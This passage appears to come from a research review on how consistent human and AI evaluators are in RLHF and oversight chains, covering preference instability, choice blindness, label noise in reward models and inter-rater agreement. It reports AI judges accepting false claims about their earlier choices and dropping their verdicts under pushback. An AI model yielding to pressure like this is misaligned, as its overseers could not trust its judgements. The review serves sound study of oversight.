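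This measure makes people look steadier than a simple retest would, since even someone who tosses a coin will score at least 50%. A person who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). That is close to the 25% Abercrombie and colleagues found. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

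Boerstler and colleagues then asked what made a pair hard. They estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used the weights to calculate a total for each patient. The closer the two totals, the less stable the person's answers tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.54 between the gap and stability on the divisive pairs). Someone can therefore have fairly steady priorities and still change their answer about a particular pair. If one patient's total is 51 points and the other's is 50, a passing thought about either can reverse the choice.

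The priorities themselves may also have shifted a little. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. With one type of model, two sessions from the same person led to the same prediction 80% of the time. The figure was only 89% for an artificial participant who always followed one fixed rule, because 60 answers are too few to identify a rule exactly. Changes in the people can therefore explain only the remaining nine points or so.

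#### Strong and slight preferences

Judgements of chatbot answers show a similar pattern. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer as before in 68% of cases. They chose the same answer in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better". Chance could easily produce a gap of that size in so few comparisons, but the kidney results, which rest on thousands of answers, point the same way. The researchers responded by testing their model only on the strong preferences, which makes the test data more reliable but removes the cases people found hardest to decide.

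Other repeat ratings moved less. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to score the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale, and included three repeats for each person. The raters gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no score moved by more than one point. The repeats came at least 12 items after the originals but in the same round, so some raters may have remembered their first answer. One point is a quarter of the scale's range, equivalent to 25 points on a 100-point slider, so it would count as inconsistent under the 15-point rule. Part of the difference from PRISM therefore comes from the scale.

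The highest figures come from a task with explicit rules. For *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single expert labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents, in which the same phrases recur. The expert gave repeated phrases the same label weeks or months apart 99% to 100% of the time. The paper describes this as an upper limit, because formulaic phrases are the easiest to label consistently. Evaluators in an oversight chain are probably about as consistent when they check whether a form is complete, and much less consistent when they decide whether a joke is hateful, although none of these studies tested either task.

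### The same case in other words

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording using data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). *PluriHarms* asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and deliberately included many borderline prompts. No prompt appeared twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs with similar meanings, and one researcher judged three of those pairs to be equivalent.

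Those three pairs produced 281 pairs of ratings. In 71% the two scores were within 15 points of each other, and in 16.7% (47 cases) they were more than 30 points apart. The rate differed greatly between the pairs:

| Topic of the two prompts | Average scores | People whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48 and 49 | 22% |
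| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 24% |

With only three pairs, the 16.7% depends heavily on which pairs were in the data. It also depends on whether the prompts in each pair were equivalent. One reactor prompt was about ignoring alarms and the other was about suppressing automatic shutdown. As a group, the raters scored the first 15 points higher. They may have seen a real difference in danger, or the word "alarms" may have made the first prompt seem more dangerous.

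The app prompts are more informative. More than a fifth of raters changed their score by over 30 points, yet the group's average hardly moved because some scores rose and others fell. An organisation that averages 90 ratings would never notice this instability, but one that collects a single rating per item would record an unstable rating as the item's score.

In the other four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues expected one prompt to seem more harmful than the other, for instance because it asked for more graphic cruelty. Raters scored the supposedly milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points in 31 of 392 cases (8%). Some of these raters may have had a reason that the researchers didn't think of.

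Changing the form of a question can affect people's answers as much as changing its words. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants two years later to talk to four models at once. Participants then ranked the models and scored each one, making both judgements about the same conversations within minutes of each other. The highest-scoring model was also ranked first in only 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% if people had ranked at random. Near-ties may explain some of the mismatch, but the pattern resembles the reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in 1971.

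The same people seemed much steadier about their general principles. When shown the statement they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Slightly under half edited it when given the chance, mostly in small ways. These figures don't show whether the statements match people's verdicts on cases. Experiments with swapped choices also suggest that agreeing with a statement labelled as one's own is much easier than writing the same statement again.

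### Choices that people fail to recognise

In experiments on *choice blindness*, researchers secretly replace a person's choice with the option they rejected and see whether the person notices. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the method to RLHF. Fifty people read pairs of chatbot answers, selected the better one and then explained their choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer, labelled in a heading as the one they had selected. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

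Many justified a choice they hadn't made. One participant had picked an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Some participants probably noticed more than they admitted, since 40% showed some sign of awareness and some explanations drew on the answer they had originally chosen.

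The 91% does not measure how often people would choose differently if asked again, because a person might miss the swap and still choose the original answer the next day. People may have missed the swap because they could not see the two answers side by side, had no prior attachment to either text and had little reason to suspect the website. Wu's experiment does undermine the practice of checking a recorded choice by asking the rater to explain it. A supervisor who does this may receive a sensible explanation even if the record is wrong, though this is an inference because the experiment did not include a supervisor.

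#### AI judges under the same test

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' answers, so Wu tried a similar trick on fifteen of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are no longer current. Each model chose between two answers and explained why. Wu then calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

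The models had an advantage over the people because their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When Wu had the models give only a choice in the first step, without any reasoning, four became significantly easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1 changed the most, from accepting 1.5% of false claims to accepting 52%. Six models still detected nearly every false claim.

Open pressure worked far better than a false record. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but pushed it to change its mind, the median model of the thirteen tested gave way 91% of the time. An AI judge can therefore repeat its verdict reliably in a neutral test but abandon it as soon as someone objects. Weak preferences seem less stable in both people and models. Wu found that models accepted false claims more readily when their first preference had been weak.

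### What unstable labels do to a reward model

A reward model learns from whatever choices the developers record. Suppose evaluators would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, but a random 20% of their labels are reversed. A will then win 74% of the recorded comparisons (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Under the usual formula, the gap between the two answers' scores falls from about 2.2 to about 1.0. The reward model still ranks A above B, but by less than half the original margin. If a random half of the labels are reversed, each answer in every pair wins 50% of the time and the gap disappears.

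Wu tested this by reversing labels in a public preference dataset and training two kinds of reward model on it. The average margin halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy, meaning how often a model scores the preferred answer higher, fell much more slowly. With 10% of labels reversed, it dropped by only 0.9 percentage points for the smaller model, so a developer who watches only accuracy could easily miss the damage.

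Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half the training labels were wrong, a reward model trained on the original labels scored the chosen answers no higher than random ones. Yet the faulty model's scores for its own choices kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so anyone looking only at those scores would have thought the selection was working.

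It also matters which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of labels with the widest margins left most of the signal intact, while reversing the 30% with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed it. This is worrying because close calls are also where people waver. However, Wu reversed every label in the narrowest group, which teaches the model the opposite of what evaluators preferred. People who waver at random would reverse at most about half of those labels, so ordinary wavering would do less harm than the experiment suggests. The 91% from the human study is not an error rate for labels either, because Wu made those swaps only after participants had chosen.

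#### The harm labels that flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues studied the effect on labels differently, by removing the raters who seemed least consistent. They compared how widely each PluriHarms rater's scores varied among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with how widely they varied among random sets of prompts. They used the ratio of the two to measure the rater's inconsistency on that theme. They then simulated panels of five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, with a score of 50 dividing harmful from harmless.

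According to the main text, removing the more inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, 17 of 150 labels differed from those of panels drawn from everyone when the panels contained only the more consistent half of raters, and 11 differed when they contained only the less consistent half. The 18.6% probably comes from adding these counts, which gives 28 labels, or 18.7%. If so, removing the more inconsistent raters changed only 17 labels, or 11.3%.

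Those raters were probably not inconsistent in the ordinary sense, because the ratio compares scores for different prompts and nobody rated the same prompt twice. Li and colleagues chose prompts ranging from harmless to very harmful. A careful rater who distinguishes a mild question about privacy from a dangerous one will give widely spread scores, and the ratio counts that spread as inconsistency.

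The raters with low ratios also gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average, so removing the other raters was bound to push borderline prompts towards "harmful". So many prompts were borderline that removing a random half of the raters would also have flipped some labels. The result shows that a small panel's verdict can depend on who sits on it, but not that the new labels were better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

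### Is it only inattention?

The kidney study gives the best evidence that contradictory answers in online studies can reveal something about people's values, and do not come only from participants clicking quickly to get paid. Boerstler and colleagues discarded any session in which a participant failed an attention check, such as by giving the kidney to a patient whose life the transplant would shorten. The remaining answers were almost perfectly stable for the easy pairs, which came up in the same sessions as the hard ones.

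Random clicking can explain at most about one of the 12 to 14 percentage points of instability on the hard pairs. Someone who clicks at random will depart from their usual answer half the time, on easy and hard pairs alike. People departed from their usual answer on at most 1% of the easy pairs, so they clicked at random on at most about 2% of trials.

On the three divisive pairs, answers that went against a person's usual choice took 11 to 14 seconds on average, compared with 9 or 10 seconds for the rest. This fits people hesitating over a close call much better than people rushing. If they had read just carefully enough to get the easy pairs right, their unstable answers should have been quick.

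Ghafouri and colleagues also reject inattention as the main explanation, but on weaker grounds. They point out that the PluriHarms raters had passed attention checks and scored unambiguous prompts sensibly, but a distracted person can still see that a question about an executive's degree is harmless. In PRISM, contradictions about greetings looked to them like non-attitudes, and those about contested topics looked like constructed preferences. They argue that inattention wouldn't produce this pattern. But they used the type of content as one criterion for classifying the cases, so their method partly created the pattern. They also attribute some of the contradictions to careless reading, including a score of 47 for an answer that only repeated the question.

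Inattention therefore probably explains some of the PRISM cases but very little of the kidney results. Planted test items have clear answers, so they will rarely expose someone who reads carefully but wavers. In the kidney study, a supervisor who tested participants only on the easy pairs would have rated nearly all of them excellent.

### Are some people less consistent than others?

Ghafouri and colleagues found no clear predictor of a rater's inconsistency ratio among the personal characteristics of 97 PluriHarms raters. They examined age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of online abuse and psychological profile. The ratio varied more between themes than between raters. A clear predictor could have helped organisations recruit more consistent evaluators. The researchers can't rule out small effects, and the doubts about what the ratio measures also apply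 here.

Some of the same traits do predict how harmful people find a prompt, so a trait can make someone stricter without making them less consistent. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings and more educated people gave lower ones, although personal traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

On the divisive pairs in the kidney study, some participants always gave the same answer and others split their answers evenly. Some of that variation arose because a pair that was a close call for one person was easy for another. Close calls were still linked to instability after Boerstler and colleagues allowed for differences between individuals. An organisation would therefore learn more about its own evaluators' consistency by repeating some cases to them than by giving them a questionnaire about their backgrounds. That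 applies especially to professionals, since the participants in the kidney study, PluriHarms and Wu's experiment all came from Prolific, a website that pays members of the public to take part in research. Trained moderators may be more consistent because they have written rules and more practice, or less consistent because they work faster.

An evaluator's current state could affect their judgements even if their lasting traits do not. Someone who has spent hours reading distressing material might begin to prefer gentler answers or stop caring about small differences, though this is still a hypothesis. When raters' judgements vary independently, their errors tend to cancel as more of them judge the same item, as happened with the app prompts. But if a whole team has had the same exhausting week, its members may all shift in the same direction, and adding more of them to the panel will not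 remove the shift.

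## Do evaluators judge cases as their stated values say they should?

Most PRISM participants still agreed with their own statements about AI two years later, but an organisation that relies on such people also needs their verdicts to follow from their statements. *Stated values* are the principles or priorities that an evaluator says should guide judgements, and a *case judgement* is the evaluator's verdict or rating on a particular output or action. The two can conflict even when both are stable. For example, a moderator might say every January that offensive jokes should stay up, yet remove the same offensive joke each time. Repeating either question alone won't reveal the conflict, so someone has to compare the moderator's stated principle with the decision.

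### How steady are stated values?

Psychologists often measure values with questionnaires based on the theory of Shalom Schwartz, who sorted values into ten types, such as security, achievement and benevolence (care for the people close to you). He arranged the types in a circle, where neighbouring types tend to go together and opposite ones tend to conflict. For example, someone who cares a lot about tradition will usually care less about novelty and excitement.

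Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020 and measured nine of these types seven times. For each value, they correlated people's rankings within the sample in one round with their rankings in another, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.53 between neighbouring rounds, one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years. Each person's own order of priorities was somewhat more stable, with an average correlation of 0.61 over twelve years, though for a quarter of people it was below 0.47.

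Noise from a single sitting probably explains much of why the correlation is only 0.53 after a year or so, which looks low for something that psychologists regard as stable. Real changes would accumulate, but the correlation hardly falls as the gap between rounds grows. As a rough calculation, if every round adds the same amount of noise and people's real priorities drift at a constant rate, the fall from 0.532 after one year to 0.441 after twelve implies that real priorities correlate at about 0.98 from one year to the next and about 0.8 over twelve years.

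The results of *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* (2022) fit this reading. Retest correlations were 0.71 to 0.78 for four broad groups of values, and combining values into a broad score averages out some of the noise in the individual scores. Long studies of adults are still rare, and *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023) describes the earlier evidence as scarce and largely inconclusive.

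### How well do values predict what people do?

Steady values would help a supervisor more if they predicted conduct. In *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022) looked at earlier studies of moral values and specific behaviours and found no significant correlations above the range of 0.2 to 0.3. Correlations that size mean that values explain 4% to 9% of the variation in behaviour. A supervisor who used a correlation of 0.2 to guess whether someone was above or below the median on some behaviour would be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In their own three studies, general moral values were again poor predictors of what people reported doing, such as following COVID-19 rules. Values worded for the particular situation predicted behaviour somewhat better.

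Attitudes toward a particular thing predict behaviour better than general values do. Stephen Kraus combined 88 studies in a 1995 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and later behaviour. In *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, Glasman and Albarracín (2006) pooled 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants and found a stronger link when attitudes were stable and easy to recall, for example because people had direct experience of the thing. A moderator who applies a hate speech rule every day may therefore follow their own view of it more closely than a newcomer would, although the 2006 meta-analysis did not cover moderators.

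The measured link between values and behaviour also depends on how many acts researchers count. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina and colleagues (2019) found that values correlated only weakly with most single behaviours, but the correlation averaged 0.37 when they combined many behaviours into one score. Before combining the behaviours, they reversed the sign of those that correlated negatively with a value. If they took the signs from the same data, chance would have raised the result slightly.

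The correlation should still increase somewhat, because the accidents that affect single acts cancel out in an average. If a value correlates at 0.15 with each of 20 verdicts, and the verdicts correlate at 0.1 with each other, the value will correlate at about 0.39 with their average. A rater who says that safety comes first will probably be stricter than colleagues over a month, but it is hard to predict from that statement how they will judge the next answer.

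The link is also stronger for some values than others. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found that tradition and stimulation related strongly to the behaviours that express them, while benevolence, security, conformity and achievement related only marginally. They suggest that social pressure may explain the difference. If nearly everyone helps a neighbour because others expect it, how much a person values helping will predict little about whether they help. Written rules could have the same effect on moderators, so a weak link between a moderator's values and verdicts might mean that the moderator is following the rules, which is what the platform wants.

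None of these studies asked people to judge AI outputs, but PRISM comes closer. Before talking to a chatbot, participants used sliders to say how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity. After a conversation, they rated the model on the same qualities and said how much each had mattered to their choice. Researchers can therefore compare a person's general priorities with a particular rating and the reasons given for it.

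A gap between priorities and ratings may still be harmless. If all the answers to a question are accurate, even a rater who cares most about accuracy has to choose on something else, such as tone. A fair comparison needs answers that differ in the quality the rater claims to care about most. People also reported their reasons after choosing, and people can give reasons for choices they never made.

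### Defending the opposite answer

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested how firmly people hold the moral opinions they give in a survey. They approached 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated current issues, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

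Participants then turned back to the first page to read out and explain three of their answers. As they turned the pages, a slip with the original statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, uncovering a reworded set. Two of the three statements they read out now meant the opposite, but their ratings were unchanged.

Participants noticed 47% of these reversals, either correcting them or saying afterwards that something had felt wrong. But 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know which answers Hall and colleagues had reversed judged that 53% of participants argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. The missed reversals shifted answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Participants missed almost a third of reversals even when their original answer was 1 or 9. People who described their moral opinions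 as strong were no better at noticing reversals.

Participants noticed 44% of the reversals of principles and 50% of the reversals of issues. The difference is not significant, so there is no evidence here that people are surer of their principles than of their views on particular controversies. Politically active participants noticed more of the reversed issues as they read them, perhaps because they had argued about those issues before.

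Participants had good reason to trust a form they had just filled in, and the experimenter summarised each altered answer back to them. As in Wu's rating experiment, failing to notice an altered answer does not show that someone would fill in a new form differently. But a supervisor may learn little by asking evaluators whether a record of their principles is right, because many people would probably confirm a wrong record and defend it well.

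### When cases change the principle

Stated values can also depend on which cases a person has just judged. In an experiment published in 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman had professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities judge pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. In one pair, somebody can save five people from a runaway vehicle by diverting it towards one person in one case, and by pushing one person into its path in the other. People who saw the pushing case first tended to judge the two cases more alike, and the order affected philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else.

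After the dilemmas, participants said whether they accepted general principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect. The order of the dilemmas substantially changed how many philosophers endorsed the related principles. In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported that order effects persisted among philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues, and that making people pause to consider other versions of a case did not reduce them. Trolley problems are deliberately hard, so routine cases may produce smaller effects. Still, if a company asks its raters to write down their principles after a batch of work, their answers may depend partly on the order of the cases.

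Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, saw people's principles change as they graded AI outputs. Nine experienced developers graded a language model's attempts to list the names of people, companies and other entities in tweets. They used EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's criteria into automatic checks and keeps the checks that best match the person's own grades.

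Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't foreseen, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, at first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but later accepted lists in which most entries were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. They describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade outputs to discover their criteria. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

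Suppose an evaluator grades 100 outputs and relaxes a criterion after the first 40. If 15% of outputs pass the new version but fail the old one, about six of the first 40 grades will contradict the evaluator's current view. The evaluator applied two clear standards in turn, but a supervisor who finds those grades may conclude that the evaluator is careless. Regrading the first 40 outputs would fix the problem, but telling the evaluator to concentrate would not.

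Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle if people had more time, because participants adapted their criteria to the behaviour of the particular model, and a new model could set off the drift again. They compare this with teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover what mistakes their students make. No session lasted much more than an hour, so the study was too short to show whether criteria would eventually settle, but it undermines the assumption that evaluators arrive with a complete set of criteria for developers to collect.

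Drift can do more damage when a program uses earlier answers to choose the next question. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people who, after several comparisons, simplified their rule for making moral choices, added considerations to it or replaced it entirely. When the cases had few features, one common method of choosing questions soon recovered. When the cases had many features and the change was drastic, it worked no better than asking random questions, and sometimes worse, because the program still relied on answers from before the change. These simulations don't show how often real people change in this way.

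### Preferences that go round in a circle

An evaluator can apply one rule consistently and still reach verdicts that fit no ranking. The psychologist Amos Tversky demonstrated this in 1969 with choices between gambles. The hypothetical example below applies his idea to three chatbot answers.

| Answer | Accuracy (0–10) | Clarity (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 7 |

The evaluator says that accuracy matters most, but treats a one-point difference in accuracy as too small to matter and picks the clearer answer. The evaluator therefore prefers B to A, and C to B. But A is two points more accurate than C, so the evaluator prefers A to C. These preferences are *intransitive* because they form a circle with no best answer.

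This evaluator would make the same choices if shown the same pairs next week, so a repeat test would find no inconsistency. But a reward model has to give each answer a single score, and no three numbers can put B above A, C above B and A above C. Each answer wins one comparison and loses one, so the usual formula gives all three the same score. Someone who tossed a coin for every pair would produce the same result on average.

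Tversky only tested people who had already shown signs of this pattern, so his experiment does not show how common it is. In 2011 Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that much of the evidence for intransitive preferences also fits people who have an ordinary ranking at any one moment but change it between trials. A supervisor could tell the two apart by repeating each pair several times, because the evaluator in the example would always choose the same option from a pair, while someone with a shifting ranking would not.

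### When is a mismatch an error?

Some mismatches between evaluators' verdicts and their stated values are clearly mistakes. An evaluator may forget a criterion, misread an answer or be swayed by the order of the cases, and would usually correct the verdict after noticing the mistake. Other mismatches occur for good reasons, so a supervisor who treats every mismatch as an error will change some sound judgements.

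People often hold several values without a fixed rule for trading one off against another. Van den Berg and colleagues point out that a standard questionnaire lets people call every value important without having to choose between them. In their example, a civil servant generally puts fairness above loyalty and so refuses to issue a permit to a friend without due procedure. If that friend and a stranger were drowning and the civil servant could save only one, nobody would expect the civil servant to decide by tossing a coin. The civil servant's stated preference for fairness over loyalty was sincere but not meant to cover every case.

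Evaluators may also learn from a case. The developers who relaxed their rule about proper nouns had seen what the model could produce, and had some reason to think the original rule was too strict. Their later grades matched their stated criteria less well than their early ones, but may have been closer to what they wanted.

Two people who share the same values can judge a case differently because they hold different factual beliefs. For *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues showed people 15 pairs of videos of a self-driving car. Each pair contained a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Participants chose which they preferred, knowing that their choices were meant to improve the car. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched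 neither video.

People who had seen the crash leaned more towards cautious driving than people who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small: in random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary ratings is uncertain.

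All of these people may have wanted the car to arrive quickly without hurting anyone. They disagreed about whether this car could drive fast safely. Someone who says "safety first" and then prefers the faster drive may think the car is competent. In that case, a supervisor who wants a different verdict should correct that belief rather than the evaluator's values.

Dandekar and colleagues also argue that evaluators should judge a system in training by what it will realistically be able to do afterwards, not by what a perfect driver could do. In a simulation, an agent crossed a grid with cliffs and made a random move 0%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, while simulated evaluators assumed one of those rates. The agent did best when evaluators assumed the correct rate, except at 10%, where it did better under evaluators who assumed it never moved at random.

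Hall's participants gave persuasive reasons for views they had just rejected, so asking evaluators to explain a mismatch may not reliably separate errors from exceptions. A stronger test would apply the stated reason to new cases. If a moderator says that a slur was acceptable because the author was quoting an attacker, a supervisor can mix in other quotations and see whether the moderator allows those too. The moderator should allow them if the exception is real, but probably won't if the reason was an excuse. None of the experiments above tested this with an actual supervisor.

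### Revising principles and verdicts together

If both principles and verdicts can be wrong, it makes sense to use each to correct the other. The philosopher John Rawls used the term *reflective equilibrium* for the state people reach when their principles and considered judgements about cases fit together.

Suppose a platform forbids every post that contains a racial slur, and a moderator reviews a post in which a woman repeats a slur that a stranger shouted at her. The moderator is sure that the post should stay up, so she adds an exception for people who report abuse. Then she remembers removing a journalist's account of a similar attack. The exception covers that post too, so she reverses her decision to remove it.

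The argument for working this way is that people who write rules can't foresee every case and people who decide cases make mistakes, so both the rules and the verdicts should be open to correction.

This leaves the layer above in an oversight chain without a fixed standard to enforce. If a moderator can answer every complaint by revising the rule, the supervisor can never show that a verdict broke it. The supervisor can check only whether the moderator's rules and verdicts are consistent, and a prejudiced moderator can make them consistent as easily as a fair one. Two careful moderators may also settle on different rules after seeing the same posts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results suggest that even one moderator might settle on a different rule after seeing the posts in another order.

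An organisation can avoid part of this problem by separating the right to propose a change from the right to make it. Moderators apply the current version of the rule and record their objections. The layer above revises the rule from time to time and has the affected cases judged again. This way there is always a standard to enforce, even though it changes. Until a rule is revised, some evaluators will have to give verdicts they think are wrong, like the developer who marked down an acceptable output for the sake of consistency. If they don't record their disagreement, the people above them will see only a verdict that follows the rule, and no reason to change the rule.

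## How much do evaluators disagree, and what happens when their judgements are combined?

Evaluators asked to record their objections to a rule often object to different things, or disagree about what the rule already says. Early figures on disagreement came from people choosing between two chatbot answers, where random choices would agree about half the time. In 2022 OpenAI reported that the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic reported the same year that its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. Evaluators now judge many more kinds of output, and how well they agree depends heavily on the task.

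### Agreement in recent studies

Evaluators agree fairly well when a question has an answer they can check. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), two people marked 60 answers as correct, incorrect or ambiguous and agreed on 52 (kappa 0.75). Some safety judgements come close. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two product professionals judged whether AI agents that operate phones had acted safely, acted unsafely or merely failed at the task. They agreed on 85% of 40 borderline outputs (kappa 0.75).

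The same people agree less as the judgement gets more complicated. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of annotators reached kappas of 0.74 to 0.82 on a clear yes-or-no label. Kappa fell to 0.49 to 0.61 on whether an answer gave substantive help or only cautious, partial help, and to 0.08 to 0.25 on a score covering five aspects of the request's intent.

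Agreement is also lower on borderline cases. In *BabelSafe* (2026), people working in 13 language settings judged whether texts broke a stated safety rule. Their judgements matched the dataset's labels, which a language model had produced, 81.6% of the time overall but only 72.6% for answers written to fall close to the rule's boundary. These figures don't measure how often people agreed with one another.

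AI judges can agree with people more often than people agree with one another. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), three people rated unsafe content in models' reasoning from 1 to 5. Pairs of them gave the same score 80.9% of the time, while AI judges matched a person's score 84.7% of the time. This doesn't mean the AI judges are more accurate. Suppose each person independently gives the more common of two verdicts 80% of the time. Two people will then agree on 68% of cases, while a judge that always gives the more common verdict will agree with each person on 80%, even if that verdict is wrong.

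People agree less about which of two answers they prefer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people compared or scored the same pair of answers. Preferences conflicted on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Kappa, in a version that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

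PluriHarms (Li and colleagues) gives no single figure for how much lay raters agree about harm, but it shows where they differ. Its 100 raters gave three plainly harmful prompts an average harm score of 92 out of 100 and three plainly harmless ones an average of 7. Their scores varied most for prompts written to fall in the middle or upper middle of the scale. PluriHarms has many such prompts, so its raters probably disagreed more than they would over ordinary requests.

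#### Physicians and psychiatrists

Experts also disagree. OpenAI's HealthBench tests models' answers to health questions, and physicians helped validate it by judging whether answers met written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance agreement would be about 65% and kappa a little under 0.4.

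Borgohain and Mariathas also quote HealthBench's range of 55% to 75% for agreement between physicians. This probably refers to F1 scores, which they elsewhere give as 0.57 to 0.73. The version of F1 they report gives the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as the common ones, so it is lower than simple agreement.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health messages on eight factors. The psychiatrists first had a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. *Intraclass correlations* estimate how much of the variation in scores reflects differences between the answers rather than differences between raters and random error. In this study, they ranged from 0.09 for how clearly an answer stated the AI's limits to 0.30 for active listening.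 By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor.

The psychiatrists' scores were fairly close together even though their correlation was low. On a five-point scale, a score was on average about half a point from the mean of the three. If most answers are of similar quality, even small differences between raters make up much of the variation in scores and lower the correlation, just as kappa falls when one verdict is rare.

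Evaluators' scores differed more for answers about suicide (0.60 points from the mean) than for answers about ADHD (0.46). The paper's abstract describes suicide and self-harm as producing the most disagreement, but scores differed slightly more for answers that might reinforce hallucinations.

### Why evaluators disagree

Two evaluators may disagree because one was careless, the case is hard, they read a criterion differently, or they hold different values. Several of these causes can affect the same case, and each needs a different response.

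Carelessness probably explains a small share of disagreement in well-run studies. Only 8 of the 108 participants in PluriHarms failed an attention check, and Li and colleagues excluded them. Zhang and colleagues found that false or broken answers contributed to 14% of the conflicting preferences they examined in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some raters may have missed the error, while others noticed it but thought it mattered less.

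Careless labels are hard to identify afterwards. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a reward model trained partly on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In 26% of pairs, the trained model still scored the answer the human had rejected higher. GPT-4 agreed with the human label in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model contradicted it both before and after training on that data, compared with 86% where the reward model matched it both times. Some of the disputed labels are probably mistakes, but the two models could also share a preference that the rater did not have.

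Cases can be hard because evaluators lack information. Physicians split on 28.0% of HealthBench cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in medicine itself. Perhaps physicians know which medical questions remain open and agree that a good answer should admit it, but make different assumptions about a patient's missing details. Adding those details should therefore reduce disagreement, although these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

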